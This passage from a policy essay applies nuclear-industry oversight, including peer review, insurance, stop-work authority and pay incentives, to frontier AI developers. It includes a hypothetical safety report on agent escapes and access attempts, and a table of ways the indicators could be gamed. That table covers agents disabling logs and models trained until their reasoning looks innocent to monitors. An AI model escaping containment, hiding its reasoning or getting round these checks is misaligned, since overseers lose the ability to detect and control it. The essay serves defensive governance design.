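Peer evaluation has some of the best evidence in its favour, though only as part of a package with regulation and training. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, attributed its success to chief executives' involvement, an exclusive focus on nuclear safety, industry support, independence and accountability, including numerical grades that affected insurance rates. INPO has also grown large enough to do the work properly, with 300 staff and about 60 people on loan from the industry (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*).

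After Deepwater Horizon, nuclear executives told Claims Journal (2010) that other industries could use parts of their industry's model. One of them said that a body like the nuclear industry's would have shared lessons about well pressure among oil companies long before the accident. He said his own industry cooperates because "we sink or swim together".

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that AI developers are in the same position, because a disaster at one company could turn the public against all of them. Each has a reason to spend less on safety, since its rivals would share the damage to the industry's reputation. Trout sees the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, as the beginnings of an INPO, but thinks it is still very far from being one. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*,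 also draw on aviation and nuclear power, and conclude that voluntary bodies like the Forum can play an important part.

#### Secrets and insurance

If AI developers copied INPO exactly, Google's engineers would spend two weeks inside Anthropic and would remember what they learned about its training methods. But a reviewer can examine how a company isolates agents, keeps logs and responds to an escape without learning how to train a better model. The review body's own staff could handle anything more sensitive. Competition alone need not rule out such visits, since INPO has continued its work even though many reactors now sell electricity at market prices.

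Insurance is harder to replace. Trout notes that Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited requires its customers to join INPO and considers INPO's inspections when it sets premiums. The insurer is a mutual, owned by the companies it insures, which share the cost of one another's accidents. In 2025, by contrast, insurers covered only small and medium-sized AI accidents. Trout wants a law requiring leading developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual of their own. He works for an AI insurance company, so he has a financial interest in such a law.

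Thomas's own account of nuclear history in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026) also gives reason for doubt. In 1975 Congress made reactor owners share the cost of accidents too large for ordinary insurance, yet the owners didn't create an effective body to police one another until after Three Mile Island. Thomas adds that private nuclear insurers provide policies of only $500 million, less than the cover for a single airliner. An AI catastrophe could cost far more, and an insurer would struggle to price the risk because the data are secret and quickly go out of date.

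#### Compulsory membership

Another weakness of voluntary membership is that the companies that most need inspecting can stay out. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that several nuclear start-ups are balking at joining INPO itself. Thomas noted that xAI was the only major frontier developer outside the Frontier Model Forum.

Thomas would make membership compulsory. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. An AI version would give every member a seat on its board, alongside government-approved independent directors. Minor changes to tests could take effect at once, and the body could fine a developer or suspend a model. Because Congress would authorise the arrangement, rivals could agree on safety rules without breaking competition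 law.

The idea spread quickly in 2026. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Google adopted the structure in its own June proposal. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a similar body on 14 July, and that within days Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Hassabis, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, all supported outside testing before release.

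Critics object to letting developers write the rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argues that companies that might benefit from weak oversight should advise on the standards but not set them. Under ARI's preferred plan, private examiners might help with the checking, but only the government could impose binding consequences. *Beyond Training* (2026) rated technical safeguards under four forms of governance and found industry self-regulation without an independent certifier the weakest. Three of the safeguards would not work under it because they need a trusted outsider to verify them. The paper did not rate an industry body with independent auditors, which could do better.

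FINRA has more than 3,000 members, while an AI body might have a dozen, each powerful enough to resist it. Thomas admits this but says a dozen companies are also easier to watch. Ratings would be somewhat less effective in such a small group. An AI executive could dismiss a low rank among 12 companies as the opinion of a few rivals more easily than a nuclear executive could dismiss seeing his plant near the bottom of a long list.

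Peer evaluation could work for AI only if a government backed it, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Whoever runs the evaluations should send each rating to the chief executive and every outside director at the same time. Peach Bottom's directors did not receive the ratings until the plant had closed.

### Authority to stop work

Reactor operators can order a shutdown, but most nuclear oversight committees cannot. Under INPO's principles, executives should support operators who choose the cautious course. On *Deepwater Horizon*, the people who should have stopped work accepted a comforting explanation for a failed test.

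AI developers can halt work more easily than plant operators can. Stopping or restarting a reactor or a refinery unit can be dangerous, whereas engineers can save a training run, stop it and later continue from the same point. The main loss is time. A hypothetical run on 100,000 chips, at $2 per chip per hour, costs $200,000 an hour, so a two-day halt would waste at most $9.6 million of computing. The board could approve that loss in advance, so that an engineer on duty at night could stop the run without first having to justify it to anyone.

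Restarting a run should be harder than stopping it, because the manager who restarts it has a deadline to meet. This holds even if the engineer who stopped it may have been wrong. After a serious incident, the committee could keep the decision to restart for itself and ask managers to show that the risk was below a limit set beforehand. Some researchers call this burden of proof "affirmative safety", a principle they take from nuclear regulation.

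A shutdown has to reach every copy of the model. Stopping a training run does not stop agents already working on another company's computers, so developers need to rehearse the shutdown as well as write a rule for it.

Competition is the biggest threat to this practice. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that developers' policies set conditions for halting development when safeguards fell short. Thomas reports that Anthropic has since given up its guarantee on new releases because it saw little sense in acting alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". *Coordinated Pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes that when one developer finds a dangerous ability in a model, it and its competitors should all pause related work until they have suitable safeguards. Such an agreement might break competition law unless a government allowed it.

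A founder who controls the votes can replace directors who refuse a restart. The duty engineer's authority would still be valuable at such a company, because an escape can do most of its damage before any director hears of it.

### Pay tied to safety

Industrial experience gives more support for removing bad incentives, such as the production bonuses at Davis-Besse, than for adding good ones, such as Transocean's safety bonus.

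An AI developer could make part of a manager's bonus depend on closing audit findings by their original deadlines. But many AI researchers and executives get most of their wealth from shares. If a manager has $10 million in shares and a successful launch raises their value by 5%, the manager gains $500,000, five times as much as a $100,000 safety bonus. A bonus would have even less influence on a founder with billions of dollars in shares.

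Delayed payment would work better. The company could release some of a manager's shares only after two or three years, and cancel them if an investigation showed that the manager had hidden an incident. Developers have sometimes disclosed incidents months late, so a manager might receive an annual bonus before the board learned of an incident. The penalty should be for concealment and not for the incident, because penalizing incidents would give managers even more reason to hide them.

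A board committee that reviews what the bonus scheme rewards should also review what the training scores reward, a set of incentives with no equivalent at a refinery. If the score in reinforcement learning counts only finished tasks, training may favour agents that finish by getting around restrictions.

### A hypothetical quarterly report

The report below is for the safety committee of an imaginary AI developer with three training runs. Run A trains a large general model, Run B trains one that writes software, and Run C trains a small experimental model that the company is testing for hacking ability. All figures and thresholds are hypothetical.

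| Indicator, July to September | Run A | Run B | Run C | Private session with the auditor if | Halt if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts at unauthorised access per 10,000 agent tasks | 0.4 | 0.6 | 9.0 | Above 2 | An agent enters an outside system |
| Share of agent activity in the logs | 99.9% | 99.6% | 97.2% | Below 99% | Below 95% |
| Staged escapes caught within 15 minutes | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 18 or fewer | 14 or fewer |
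| Urgent safety fixes past their original deadline | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 or more | A containment fix is over 30 days late |
| Known misbehaviour that monitors spotted in written reasoning (previous quarter in brackets) | 88% (96%) | 91% (92%) | 90% (90%) | Down 5 points or more | Below 70% |
| Safety concerns from staff | 6 | 0 | 5 | None, or one unanswered for 30 days | The auditor confirms that a manager hid a serious incident |

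The monitoring team missed six staged escapes in Run C, which crosses a threshold for halting the run. Managers should have stopped it on the day of the sixth miss, without waiting for the quarterly report. Directors use the report to check that they did, and the committee then decides whether to allow a restart.

Combining the figures for all three runs would have hidden one of the other warnings about Run C. Its agents made 90 attempts at unauthorised access in 100,000 tasks, or 9 per 10,000. Run A's agents made 80 attempts in two million tasks, and Run B's agents made 54 in 900,000. The company-wide rate is therefore 0.75 per 10,000, well below the threshold of 2.

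Run A needs a private session because monitors have become worse at spotting misbehaviour in its reasoning. Run B has low rates of attempted access, but four fixes are late and none of its staff has raised a concern, which may mean that they are satisfied or that they are afraid to speak. The auditor would meet the committee without executives and bring the underlying records.

The two thresholds for staged escapes allow for luck. A team that catches 95% of escapes on average would still catch 18 or fewer out of 20 about a quarter of the time. That is acceptable because the score only triggers a private session, which takes an hour or two. A team that catches 90% on average would catch 14 or fewer only about 1% of the time, so a halt would seldom be a false alarm.

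Managers, staff or the agents themselves could distort every line.

| Indicator | How it could mislead | What the auditor could do |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | Managers add thousands of easy tasks, or label attempts as software errors | Recount a random sample from the raw logs |
| Activity in the logs | The logging system misses activity it cannot detect, or an agent disables it | Compare the logs with separate network and computing records |
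| Staged escapes | Someone warns the staff on duty, or stages only obvious escapes | Choose the times and methods in secret |
| Late fixes | Managers downgrade a fix so that it no longer counts as urgent | Review every downgrade and every new deadline |
| Written reasoning | Engineers train the model until its reasoning looks innocent | Keep a private set of tests and examine the training methods |
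| Staff concerns | Managers discourage complaints or close them too soon | Survey staff anonymously and call people whose cases managers closed |

No research shows that these are the right thresholds. A real committee would have to set them from its first few quarters of data, and managers should not be able to change them without the committee's approval. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes a similar system for the federal government, in which developers would file quarterly disclosures based on measures an auditor can check, including how well people oversee automated AI research, and would report important changes within four business days.

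The easiest way to game the report is to leave out a run. A manager could split a large run into several that fall below the reporting limit, or rename an old run so that its bad quarters disappear from the trend. The auditor should compare the list of runs with the company's computing bills and ask what used any computing the listed runs don't account for.
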